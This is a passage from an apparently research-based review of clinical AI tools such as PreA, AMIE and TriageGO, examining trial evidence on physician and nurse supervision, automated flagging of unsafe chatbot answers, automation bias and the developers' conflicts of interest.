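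Basu's second criticism concerns the comparison with usual care. Almost any structured report would seem more helpful than the patient's age and sex, which helps explain the jump from 1.73 to 3.69. Tao and colleagues express this as a 113.1% increase, but that figure depends on how the scale is numbered. If the same five answers were numbered from 0 to 4, the increase would be 268%. The rise of about two points is easier to interpret. These specialists normally received only the patient's age and sex, so the comparison is fair for these hospitals, but it doesn't show how PreA would compare with a general practitioner's letter or a good paper form.

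Basu regards consultation length as the most reliable of the three outcomes because it came from the chatbot platform and hospital records, but the specialists knew when they had a full report and controlled their own pace. A shorter visit is also not necessarily better. Usual consultations were already very short, at 4.41 minutes, and a doctor who saves a minute may be working efficiently or may have stopped asking questions too soon.

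The trial's most serious gap is its lack of a safety endpoint. Tao and colleagues did not check diagnoses against a reference standard or count repeat visits, delayed diagnoses or harm to patients. Basu wants future trials to count how often PreA omits an important finding, includes an unsupported one or leads the doctor to focus on the wrong diagnosis. Until then, he recommends using such tools under a clinician's supervision and sending uncertain cases to a clinician.

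He also worries about fairness. Hospitals with the fewest doctors have the most reason to let a chatbot work unsupervised, so poorer patients could end up talking mainly to software while richer patients still see doctors. Tencent, which owns WeChat, supplied computing resources and technical support for PreA, whose developers are discussing commercial licences. Basu does not think this undermines the findings, but says a closed commercial tool is harder for others to test.

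### Did the specialists correct PreA?

The specialists could override anything in the report by reaching a different conclusion. The trial did not record when they did so, which leaves only indirect evidence from their notes.

Tao and colleagues trained a program to distinguish doctors' notes on patients who had used PreA from notes on patients who had not. It did little better than chance, which the researchers took as strong evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. The test could have detected widespread copying, but copying was difficult anyway because the report was on the patient's phone. It could easily have missed a few cases where a doctor accepted a wrong diagnosis and reworded it. Basu makes a similar point and would prefer a direct record of which suggestions doctors accepted, changed or rejected.

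The researchers also compared PreA's reports with the notes specialists wrote afterwards. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and the recommended tests in 70.7%. The reports and notes disagreed outright in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the part of the report. In most of the remaining cases, the doctor had left that part of the notes blank.

Some of this agreement may reflect automation bias, because the specialists had read PreA's suggestions first. A trial can test for that by having doctors record their opinion before they see the software's, or by having an independent panel decide which diagnosis was correct. Tao and colleagues did have experts rate the quality of PreA's reports and the doctors' notes. The reports scored much higher, at 4.49 against 2.49 out of 5 for diagnosis. But the comparison included blank notes, and a hurried doctor's notes serve a different purpose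 from a full referral report.

### Nurses and a language model at a hospital reception

An earlier trial came closer to testing routing. At large hospitals in China, nurses at reception desks tell patients which department to go to and answer questions about forms, opening hours and medicines. In *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model*, Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared nurses alone with nurses assisted by a chatbot at a hospital in Shenzhen. They analysed results for 2,164 patients, 1,080 of whom had the chatbot. About 41% of the questions in the chatbot group were about which department to visit.

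The chatbot used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, together with local information that the researchers had collected from recorded conversations at reception desks. It answered most questions itself. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *From general to specific*, explain how the system decided which answers a nurse should see first. It ran three checks on each answer:

- It compared the wording with a list of phrases that signal uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure".
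- A separate model, GPT-4, assessed whether the answer was helpful, logical and safe.
- A third program checked the answer against the hospital's own information.

If an answer failed the checks, the system alerted a nurse, who reviewed it and could change it before the patient received it. This is prior approval, but only for answers the software flags.

The researchers later reviewed the answers and identified 40 as uncertain or potentially harmful. The system had flagged 34 of these, a sensitivity of 85.0% (95% confidence interval 70.2% to 94.3%), but had missed the other six, about one in seven. The published rates imply only two false alarms, so nurses had a small workload, reviewing about 36 of the 1,080 cases, or one in 30. The researchers could have made the checks stricter and accepted more false alarms, the same trade-off as in choosing a threshold for the Marburg Heart Score.

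Patients in the chatbot group were more satisfied (3.91 against 3.39 out of 5) and had to repeat questions less often (3.2% of cases against 14.4%). The answers scored much higher for empathy and completeness, but not significantly higher for accuracy or safety. For questions about which department to visit, the average safety score was 3.85 with the chatbot and 3.92 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

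In one of the researchers' examples, a polite and detailed answer is still dangerous. A parent reports that a child who has been coughing is now wheezing and has suddenly said it is hard to breathe. The nurse sends them straight to the emergency department and offers to alert the staff there. The chatbot recognises possible asthma but first directs them to the children's department on the third floor, and mentions the emergency department only in its second paragraph. The nurse's answer scored 5 for safety and the chatbot's scored 1. It is unclear whether any patient in the trial received the chatbot's answer. That answer contains none of the listed phrases that signal uncertainty, so only the other two checks could have caught it.

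There is less time to correct a missed error at reception than one in PreA's report, because PreA's patients were about to see a specialist whatever the report contained. A parent who follows the wrong directions from reception may be on the way to the wrong floor before anyone notices.

The trial did not measure what happened to patients afterwards, how quickly they got answers or how much work nurses saved overall. El Arab and colleagues add that 20 nurses switched between the two groups every four hours, and that the analysis apparently did not account for differences between nurses or shifts. The published gains in satisfaction may therefore be less certain than they appear.

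### No direct comparison of integrated and standalone intake

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned patients to use the same intake system either on their own or with a clinician receiving the result. Comparing the PreA trial with Bean and colleagues' trial of standalone chatbots can't establish which arrangement is safer, because the two trials share no outcome that would show this.

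Several related trials make different comparisons. The Google study by Tan and colleagues compared two ways of designing a chatbot. *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025) describes a registered trial at a Chinese hospital, where some patients get a link to a chatbot before their appointment and others get only the usual confirmation. The registry entry, last updated in May 2025, has no results. *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2025) tested the symptom checker Ada at three emergency care sites in Berlin. Some patients used Ada before seeing a doctor, who could read a printout of the result, and the others had usual care. Satisfaction with the doctor was similar in both groups, at 78.5 and 80.8 out of 100.

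The closest match is a German trial of the DASI app at two out-of-hours practices (Noack, Antweiler and colleagues, 2026, *Taking a closer look*). All 986 patients in the analysis were asked to answer the app's questions about their symptoms. In some weeks they did so before the consultation and the doctor could read a summary, while in other weeks they did so afterwards, so the doctor had no summary. The researchers chose the order of the weeks at random. Three experienced general practitioners, who did not know which group each patient was in, then reviewed the cases and agreed on the correct diagnoses.

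Giving doctors the patient's history in advance did not detectably improve their diagnoses, which matched the panel's in 57.6% of cases with the summary and 59.1% without it. The confidence interval makes an improvement of more than about five percentage points unlikely. The PreA trial lacked this kind of diagnostic outcome.

Unlike PreA, DASI follows a fixed set of branching questions, uses no language model and does not suggest diagnoses, and these differences could matter. The practices also excluded patients who were obviously in an emergency, for whom a missed symptom would have mattered most. Both groups saw a doctor, so the trial cannot show what happens to patients who have only the software's advice. To find out, researchers would need to give two groups the same chatbot before they seek care, connect only one group to a clinic, and track everyone's outcomes.

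## A physician watching live with power to stop: the AMIE study in Boston

In the AMIE study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, a physician watched every patient's conversation with the chatbot live and could end it at any point, whereas in the PreA trial no doctor saw any of the conversation until the chatbot had finished its report. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google chatbot that takes a medical history by text and then suggests possible diagnoses. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes the study as Google's first step beyond simulated cases for AMIE. The results came out in March 2026 and appeared in *The Lancet* in October (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).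 Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work.

Every patient in the study used AMIE under supervision, and there was no comparison group. The study can therefore show whether live supervision is workable and what supervisors did, but not whether it changed how patients fared.

### How the supervision worked

The patients had booked a prompt appointment at the hospital's primary care clinic for a new problem that was not an emergency. Up to five days before the visit, each patient opened AMIE on a laptop or desktop computer and joined a video call to share their screen. The supervising physician followed the chat through that call, with camera and microphone off. Seven supervisors divided the work between them. They had to stop the conversation if any of these occurred:

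- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress related to the chatbot
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to end the session

The researchers kept these criteria broad on purpose, and the one on clinical harm leaves most to the supervisor.

After the chat, the supervisor held a safety debrief with the patient. Research staff then sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician due to see the patient. AMIE gave patients a list of possible diagnoses and, in some cases, next steps to raise at the appointment, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. AMIE also wrote a full plan for tests and treatment, but the researchers kept it for their own analysis and did not show it to patients or clinicians.

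The researchers had also planned to pause the whole study after the first ten patients. They stopped recruiting and read all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision was working. They then continued without changing the protocol.

### No stops, but several corrections

Of the 114 patients who started a conversation, 100 finished it and 98 went on to see a clinician. The supervisors stopped no conversations under the four criteria.

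They did step in without stopping it. The results released in March list three occasions, during the chat or at its end, on which a supervisor spoke to the patient:

- One supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have.
- Another clarified which changes should prompt the patient to seek emergency care.
- A third corrected AMIE, which had placed the patient's past surgery in the future.

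Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to "as many as six" conversations. It also mentions one made-up statement by AMIE.

In the first two remarks on the March list, the physician added something that bears directly on how urgently a patient needs care, yet neither was counted in the study's main safety measure. The 95% confidence interval for three corrections in 100 conversations runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, and for six in 100 from about 2% to 13%. Nobody can know whether any of these patients would have come to harm without the remark, because they all had an appointment within days.

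Eight physicians later graded the conversations, excluding any they had supervised. They rated AMIE's history-taking highly overall, but found its questions about past illness inadequate in two conversations and its questions about medicines inadequate in one. They also graded AMIE's plans, which patients never saw, against those of the treating clinicians, without being told which was which. They rated two of AMIE's 98 plans unfavourably for safety and none of the clinicians', a difference that could be due to chance. Because patients never saw AMIE's plans, the supervisors had no reason to stop a conversation over one. The finding of zero stops therefore applies to a chatbot that takes a history and lists possible diagnoses. A chatbot that also told patients which treatment to start would need its own test.

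### What zero in 100 shows

A study that observes no events has not shown that the true rate is zero. Suppose that supervisors would stop a share *p* of all such conversations in the long run. The chance that one conversation passes without a stop is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 100 independent conversations all do so is (1 − *p*)^100. Even fairly high values of *p* leave a reasonable chance of seeing no stops:

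| True stop rate | Chance of no stops in 100 conversations |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |

The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. Statisticians often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of observations and here gives 3%.

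So the study is good evidence against a stop rate much above 3%, but it provides little evidence about lower rates. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits scheduled during the study period. If all those patients had used AMIE, a 3% rate would have meant about 43 stops. To lower the upper bound to one in 1,000, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 consecutive conversations without a stop.

The bound also applies only to stops, which require that something goes wrong and that the supervisor notices. If supervisors recognised only half of the dangerous conversations, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous conversations would be about 6%. The study did not measure how many problems the supervisors missed.

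Patients knew that a physician was watching, which may have made the conversations go more smoothly. The researchers suspect that it discouraged people from arguing with AMIE or confronting it with claims they had found online, behavior that can lead language models to give worse advice. Patients using AMIE at home without a physician watching might behave differently.

### A clinic that had already sorted its patients

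The 3% figure holds only for patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already excluded anyone who seemed to need emergency care, and the study also left out pregnant patients and people whose main complaint concerned their mental health. These exclusions removed many of the cases most likely to trigger a stop.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 unscreened patients has an emergency and that a chatbot mishandles one emergency in five. Four in every 1,000 conversations would then be dangerous, and a study of 100 patients would have about a two-thirds chance of including none of them. If staff remove the emergencies first, the study will find no dangerous conversations, however badly the chatbot would handle an emergency.

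No patient in the Boston study went from the chat to emergency care, and the researchers acknowledge that how well AMIE would handle that situation with real patients has not been studied. Only three of the 98 patients had a final diagnosis in the category of chest pain or palpitations. The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual patients. About half were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits in that period.

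Screening did not keep out every patient the study meant to exclude. Two of the 114 patients revealed while talking to AMIE that they wanted help with a pregnancy-related or mental health problem, although the clinic's records gave a different reason for the visit. The researchers counted both as exclusions, so neither appears among the 100 completed conversations or as a safety stop. A clinic that offers a chatbot only to low-risk patients should expect some others to reach it, and needs a supervisor or a rule in the software to handle them.

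### Transcripts that arrived too late

The treating clinician was the second person who could catch an error, after the supervisor, but this check often failed because the clinician had not had a chance to review the transcript or summary before the visit. Clinicians reported this in 16 (27%) of the 60 visits for which they returned surveys. The other 38 of the 98 visits have no survey, so the clinician is known to have seen AMIE's output in only 44 of the 98.

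AMIE ran as a web application separate from the hospital's electronic records, so staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it to the clinician, which took time. Some clinicians also complained that transcripts arrived outside their usual preparation time, so they ended up reviewing the same patient twice. The researchers expect automatic delivery into the clinic's systems to help, which seems likely, though clinicians could still leave transcripts unread in the patient's record.

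The missing reviews matter because the transcripts affected care when clinicians read them. In 33 of the 44 visits the clinician found the material helpful for preparing, and in 25 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. One clinician called it somewhat harmful. In interviews, clinicians said the visit had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. A clinician who hasn't seen the transcript can't verify it, and the patient may arrive with a list of possible diagnoses that the clinician doesn't know about.

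### A different model halfway through

AMIE began the study on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 50 encounters, the team switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, because a shortage of computing power on the research system had slowed the replies. They expected only a minimal loss of quality.

That expectation may be right, but the main result combines two models. With roughly 50 conversations each, the upper bound on the stop rate for either model alone is about 5.8%. The planned safety pause came after ten patients, before the change, so the transcripts staff read then all came from the earlier model. Slow replies are a good reason to change models, since patients may give up waiting, but anyone who later investigates a conversation needs to know which model produced it.

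### The cost of a physician's attention

All seven supervisors gave interviews after the study. Much of the burden they described came before the medical conversation began. Patients needed special usernames and passwords, had to allow screen sharing and microphone access, and sometimes required step-by-step help. Seven of the 114 patients dropped out because of technical trouble on their side or departures from the protocol, and another five because the system failed. The computer requirement had already excluded people who had only a phone.

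Once a chat had started, the supervisors mostly watched. They found AMIE thorough and compared it to a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. Conversations with older patients often ran long because of slow typing, long lists of medicines and complicated histories. The supervisors worried mainly about situations that had not arisen in the study, such as AMIE failing to recognise an urgent case or a clinician fixating on its first suggestion.

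Live supervision takes a lot of physician time when few conversations need help. Assuming each conversation takes 20 minutes of a physician's time, including setup and debrief, 100 conversations take about 33 hours. That is 11 hours for each of the three corrections reported in March, or five and a half hours each if there were six. Covering all 1,452 urgent visits would take 484 hours. By comparison, PreA saved specialists a little over a minute per patient.

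Watching only the risky conversations would take less physician time, but AMIE's confidence is a poor way to identify them. After every turn, the researchers recorded the likelihood AMIE assigned to each diagnosis. Its confidence rose during the conversation whether or not it was moving toward the right diagnosis, and was no lower when its final diagnosis was wrong. The conversations to watch would have to be chosen by something else, such as the patient's symptoms or age.

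Physicians could also review chats soon afterward instead of watching every line live. At the health company Alan, physicians rate each reply of its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. In Boston, none of the three remarks listed in March required the supervisor to end the conversation. A physician who read the finished chat while the patient was still online might have made all three in a few minutes each. This would not help a patient who became distressed halfway through or closed the window early. Nobody has tested whether a quick reader would notice as much as a supervisor who watched the whole chat.

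Google has also tried a form of prior approval with actors playing patients. AMIE takes the history but gives no medical advice, and a physician later reviews its proposed diagnoses and plan before the patient hears them. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam present live supervision as one safety arrangement alongside this delayed review. Delayed review saves physician time, but like any prior approval, it makes urgent patients wait unless the software itself alerts someone.

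The physician time spent on live supervision was easy to justify in a first study with real patients, when nobody knew how often AMIE would go wrong. It is much harder to justify for routine low-risk appointments. Even so, supervisors found something to correct or add in at least 3% of conversations with carefully screened patients, which is a reason to replace live supervision with a less time-consuming check rather than remove it entirely. Google is now running a larger study with Included Health, a US virtual care provider. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes the study as nationwide and randomised, so it should have the comparison group that the Boston study lacked.

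## Emergency nurses who accept or reject an AI triage level

A triage nurse in an emergency department meets the patient in person, so she can check software's advice without the extra physician that the Boston study needed. The program TriageGO recommends a triage level from 1 to 5 while the nurse is still with the patient. The nurse then assigns the level herself, which makes this a form of prior approval. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore developed the program under the name e-triage. Their own emergency department replaced the Emergency Severity Index with it in 2017, according to Hinson (2023), one of the developers. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022) reports that hospitals in Florida and Connecticut were also using it by late 2022.

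### How TriageGO produces a level

Suppose the woman with chest pressure walks into a department that uses TriageGO. The nurse records her age, sex, main complaint and how she arrived, and measures her heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and blood pressure. The program adds the active medical problems from her health record. Nurses already collect most of this at triage, so using the program adds little work.

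From these data the program estimates the probability of three outcomes, which Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, define as follows:

- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to an intensive care unit
- emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the emergency department's decision about where the patient goes next
- admission to hospital

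The program uses a random forest, a statistical method that combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of simple questions learned from past visits. The developers train a separate model for each hospital because the same fact can mean different things in different places. For example, Levin says in *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017) that people who come by ambulance to Howard County General Hospital in Maryland tend to be among its sickest patients, while some who come to Johns Hopkins Hospital by ambulance use the ambulance only as transport.

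TriageGO then applies thresholds to these probabilities to recommend a level. If the woman's risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, her probability of admission determines whether it recommends 3, 4 or 5. The Emergency Severity Index bases levels 3 to 5 mainly on expected resources, so a nurse trained on it may disagree with TriageGO simply because the two scales measure different things.

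A nurse can also disagree with the probability or the threshold. Suppose the program estimates the woman's risk of needing critical care at 3% and recommends level 3 because the threshold for level 2 is 5%. One nurse might change this to level 2 because the woman looks grey and the nurse thinks her risk must be higher than 3%. Another might accept the 3% but consider it high enough for level 2. The first override suggests the program lacked information, and the second suggests the threshold may be too high, but the level alone does not show the nurse's reason.

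Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level and a short explanation in plain language. The explanation comes from Shapley values, which split the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average risk into a share for each input. An input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, across every possible order of adding the inputs. If the average risk were 2% and the woman's were 3%, her heart rate might add 0.8 percentage points, her age might add 0.5, and her normal oxygen level might subtract 0.3.

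The explanation shows the nurse which facts affected the estimate, but it covers only facts the model uses, and the estimate may still be wrong. TriageGO cannot assess how a patient looks, so the explanation will never mention that a patient is pale and sweating. The nurse can see this and may assign a different level from the one on the screen.

### Three departments before and after TriageGO

Taylor, Chmura and colleagues published the main evaluation of TriageGO in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system introduced the program at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before each department introduced it with the 180 days after, covering 174,648 visits in total. Levin and colleagues later used the same data for an economic study and reported the number of visits at each level, from which the figures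 for levels 1 and 2 can be calculated by subtraction.

| Triage level | Before TriageGO | After TriageGO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

The main change was a move from level 3 to levels 4 and 5. Level 3 patients often wait a long time for a bed, but departments can treat level 4 and 5 patients without one in a fast-track area. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to TriageGO.

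*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press account of the study, also reports that nurses using TriageGO identified more of the patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care, even though the share of patients rated as urgent (levels 1 and 2) fell. If the patients were otherwise similar, the nurses had become better at telling who was seriously ill.

The same account reports that patients reached their first care area sooner, and that high-acuity patients waited over two hours less before going to critical care. Triage alone is unlikely to explain the shorter wait for critical care, because patients can go there only when a bed is free, and a faster or better triage decision does not free one.

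Chest pain became more common among patients at the low levels, and shortness of breath among those at the high levels. The change for chest pain may be sound, since the pain often doesn't come from the heart. But it would put the woman with chest pressure at risk if she had to wait for an ECG in the fast-track area. A standing protocol like the one in the 21 Californian departments would get her an ECG whichever level the nurse accepted.

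Taylor and colleagues used intensive care and death to judge whether nurses had chosen the right triage level. They did not establish whether better triage improved patients' health or reduced deaths. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, write that, in AI triage generally, separating high-risk from low-risk patients well does not show that a model improves outcomes.

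### How much of the change TriageGO caused

The researchers did not randomise departments, shifts or nurses, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the results. Comparing the 180 days before with the 180 days after means comparing opposite halves of the year. If the published dates are when the first and last departments started using TriageGO, both departments' baselines would have fallen in winter and their TriageGO periods in summer. The first department's baseline would also have begun in November 2020, just before the worst winter of the COVID-19 pandemic.

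The number of visits also rose by 7,840. If all the extra visitors had minor problems, they would have raised the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 from 23.9% to 30.4%, more than half of the observed increase. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much a change in who visits could matter. Even then, about 4,500 patients would have had to move to a less urgent level for some other reason. More minor cases would also shorten the median stay, because these patients usually leave sooner.

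TriageGO probably caused a good part of the shift in levels. The program's most direct effect is on the level a patient gets, and Johns Hopkins Hospital saw a similar shift. According to *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System*, the share of patients at level 3 there fell from about 70% to 50% in the first year, while level 5 rose from under 1% to almost 10%. That was also a comparison over time, but it was made years before the pandemic.

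The effect on length of stay is less certain. Levin and colleagues could adjust only for differences they had measured, and they acknowledge that others may remain. They also say that shorter stays made room for all the extra patients, but in their own economic model, a 5% shorter stay makes room for only about 5% more visits. Visits with a completed decision about the patient's care rose by 9.6%, so roughly half of that growth needs another explanation, such as more people seeking care.

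### The authors' ties to the manufacturer

Some of the people who evaluated TriageGO also developed it and profit from it. Scott Levin co-founded StoCastic, which developed the program, in 2017, and Jeremiah Hinson, a co-author of the Yale evaluation, was the company's chief medical officer. Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company owned by Danaher, bought StoCastic in 2022. Radiometer, another Danaher company, now sells the program.

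In the economic study, which gives the fullest account of these interests, Levin and colleagues disclose that Levin, Hinson and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to royalties, and that Danaher employs both men and funded the work. Andrew Taylor, who led the Yale evaluation, reports research funding from Beckman Coulter. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same project, lists Beckman Coulter as an affiliation for three authors but lists no additional conflicts of interest.

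These ties don't make the visit counts wrong, but they matter more for the researchers' judgements, such as what to adjust for or how to calculate costs. Hospital revenue rose by $15.4 million after TriageGO was introduced. Levin and colleagues estimate that $12.6 million of this was extra operating margin if most of a department's costs stay fixed when more patients come, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same on average. For a 5% gain in efficiency at a crowded department, a hospital could pay up to $66.02 per visit for the software under the first method and $4.69 under the second. Levin and colleagues recommend the first method. They have good reason to, since a department must pay its night staff however many patients arrive, but their employer also benefits from the higher figure.

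The sales material claims larger time savings than the published study. Beckman Coulter's *The Future of Triage is Here* advertises that high-risk patients get emergency care 61 to 82 minutes sooner, citing an internal report on five hospitals. It also cites a conference abstract for the claim that decisions to admit patients come 35 minutes sooner. These figures don't contradict the 15.6-minute reduction in the typical stay because they measure different things, but a hospital cannot check the internal report. An evaluation by researchers without a stake in the product would be more useful to a buyer than another one from the same group.

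### What an agreement rate means

In 2017, nurses at Johns Hopkins Hospital accepted the AI's recommended triage level 85% of the time and overrode it the other 15%. They recorded a reason for each override, and the developers used these reasons to improve the program. An 85% acceptance rate is compatible with either excellent or poor care.

Suppose a program recommends the wrong level for 150 of every 1,000 patients. One nurse overrides exactly those 150 recommendations and gives every patient the right level. A second nurse accepts all 150 wrong levels and overrides 150 correct ones, so 300 patients end up with the wrong level. Both nurses have an agreement rate of 85%.

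High agreement between nurses and the AI may reflect good advice or automation bias. TriageGO displays its recommendation before the nurse chooses a level, so the record doesn't show what the nurse would have chosen without it. Some experiments test for automation bias by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know to be wrong.

Easy cases also raise the agreement rate. A nurse can see for herself that a healthy young man with a sore throat can wait, so she will accept a low-urgency level for him whether or not she trusts the program. If 700 of 1,000 patients are this clear and she accepts the program's level for all of them, an overall agreement rate of 85% means she rejected half of the recommendations for the other 300. A department with many minor cases could therefore report higher agreement than a trauma centre even if its nurses were more sceptical of the program.

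Taylor and colleagues compared nurses who often agreed with TriageGO with nurses who seldom did. The high-agreement group generally performed better than the program alone, while the low-agreement group always performed worse. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the program on the same patients, so the high-agreement nurses' advantage must have come from the cases in which they disagreed. This suggests that they chose their overrides well, while the low-agreement group's poor results suggest that many of its overrides were mistakes. The comparison therefore does not establish that nurses should simply agree more often.

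Nobody assigned nurses to agree or disagree, so the comparison can't show that agreeing made anyone better at triage. The researchers suggest that the high-agreement nurses may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision support software). A skilled nurse would often choose the same triage level as a good program without its help. The two groups may also have worked different shifts and seen different patients. Telling the low-agreement nurses to accept more recommendations might improve their triage, or it might remove the few overrides they got right.

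Taylor and colleagues conclude that keeping human decision-making is critical. A study by Nover and colleagues (2025), summarised by epocrates, offers less support for this. Triage nurses predicted which patients the hospital would admit and were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 85.4% for a machine-learning model. Adding the nurses' predictions did not improve the model. But predicting admission is only part of triage. A nurse's main contribution may be to notice the occasional patient who looks much sicker than the data suggest, which would hardly change average accuracy over thousands of visits.

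A single agreement rate also does not show the direction of overrides. Raising a patient from level 4 to level 2 risks overtriage, and lowering one from 2 to 4 risks undertriage. A department would learn much more by counting the two separately and checking what happened to the patients in each group. It would also need to look at accepted recommendations. The Johns Hopkins nurses had to explain only their overrides, so their reasons could not reveal a wrong level that everyone had accepted. Having to give a reason may also discourage overrides on a busy night, since accepting the level is quicker.

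### Trust, blame and freedom to disagree

Sophia Henry, who coordinated triage in the adult department at Johns Hopkins, said nurses there worried at first that the program would eliminate the need for triage nurses. She said she was very resistant to it herself but later came to love it. She explained that the program doesn't see the patient, so a nurse can still change the level of someone who looks sicker in person.

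The program also made nurses more comfortable assigning level 5, which they had rarely done before. The rise in level 5 patients is consistent with two explanations. Nurses may have learned that such patients could safely wait, or they may have felt less exposed to blame because they could point to the program's recommendation if a patient turned out to be ill.

UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts uses KATE AI, a Mednition program that also recommends an Emergency Severity Index level. The health system began a pilot at two emergency departments in February 2023 and later decided to extend it to seven, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals*. Experienced nurses worried openly about software errors and their own liability. In TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, Ken Shanahan, a senior nursing director,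 says managers worked with the nurses' union and promised that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the program.

The employer's promise addresses an imbalance in how nurses' mistakes look afterward. A nurse who rejects a correct AI triage level leaves a record that she was warned, while one who accepts a wrong level has made the same mistake as the software. If managers judge the first mistake more harshly, nurses have a reason to accept levels they doubt. The promise doesn't protect nurses from patients' lawsuits, which they may still fear.

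Shanahan also tells of a nurse who disagreed with KATE AI about how ill a patient was. About 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure, and the nurse concluded that the program must have detected something she had missed. He says this won the nurses over, but one case is poor evidence about when to trust the software. When a nurse rightly rejects a needlessly urgent level, nothing happens, so nobody tells the story. Staff who learn mainly from nurses' dramatic misses could come to defer to the software too much.

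He also reports that the accuracy of triage levels rose from about 55% to between 65% and 70%, but he doesn't give the reference standard. This would be a real improvement if reviewers compared nurses' levels with an independent expert's, but if they used KATE AI's own levels, it would show only that nurses agreed with the program more often. The Johns Hopkins and UMass accounts both come from people who ran or coordinated the projects, so they may omit nurses who remained unhappy.

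Two studies from Shanghai asked frontline nurses about AI. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 nurses, ten of whom had used AI triage. The nurses expected it to speed up decisions and reduce the effects of fatigue and inexperience. They worried about errors in complex cases, leaks of patient data and unclear boundaries between the software's role and their own. One nurse said the problem was not unwillingness to trust AI but not knowing "what its judgment logic is".

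Another nurse assumed that all such systems follow guidelines and scales, and give the same result whoever uses them. This is true of a fixed protocol but not of TriageGO, whose models are built from data on each hospital's past patients. A nurse who makes this assumption might accept a level because she thinks a guideline requires it. A few minutes of training could correct the mistake by explaining that the level is a prediction and listing the information it leaves out.

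Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed 162 nurses at nine hospitals piloting the same AI triage system. All had used it for at least three months and could override its recommendations. The survey measured psychological safety, here meaning nurses' sense that they can use, question or override the system, or report concerns about it, without fear of blame.

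Nurses who felt more psychologically safe had a more favourable attitude to the system. Attitude scores were 0.40 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in psychological safety, after accounting for how well the system suited the nurses' work and how understandable they found its reasons. Understandable reasons had about as strong a link with attitude (0.39). Jiang and colleagues also looked at whether fear of errors and liability stopped nurses who liked the system from intending to use it. They found a small effect in that direction, but the confidence interval included zero.

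The survey suggests that nurses who feel free to disagree with the software are also more willing to use it, so a hospital need not discourage overrides to win nurses' acceptance. It cannot show which comes first, because nurses answered all the questions at one time, and those who like a system may also feel more comfortable criticising it. The survey also did not count overrides. A nurse may say she feels free to reject recommendations and still accept nearly all of them when 30 people are waiting. Comparing the survey answers with each hospital's override records, including how often the overrides were right, would show whether nurses who feel free to disagree do so, and with good judgment.

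## Automated routing in general practice and cancer care

A nurse who uses TriageGO has the patient in front of her when she sees the recommended triage level. In general practice and cancer care the patient is usually at home, so staff can correct a wrong decision only once they open a request, an appointment list or an alert, which may take minutes or a whole weekend.

### From an online request to an appointment

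When the woman with chest pressure sends her request on Monday morning, most English practices handle it through what Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, call assisted triage. A form collects her answers, and a person decides what to do. That person may be a receptionist, pharmacist, nurse or general practitioner (GP), according to *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice*, which followed several UK practices over time. They may work in a triage room or at home, and pass on the decision through the patient's record, a shared list or a sticky note.

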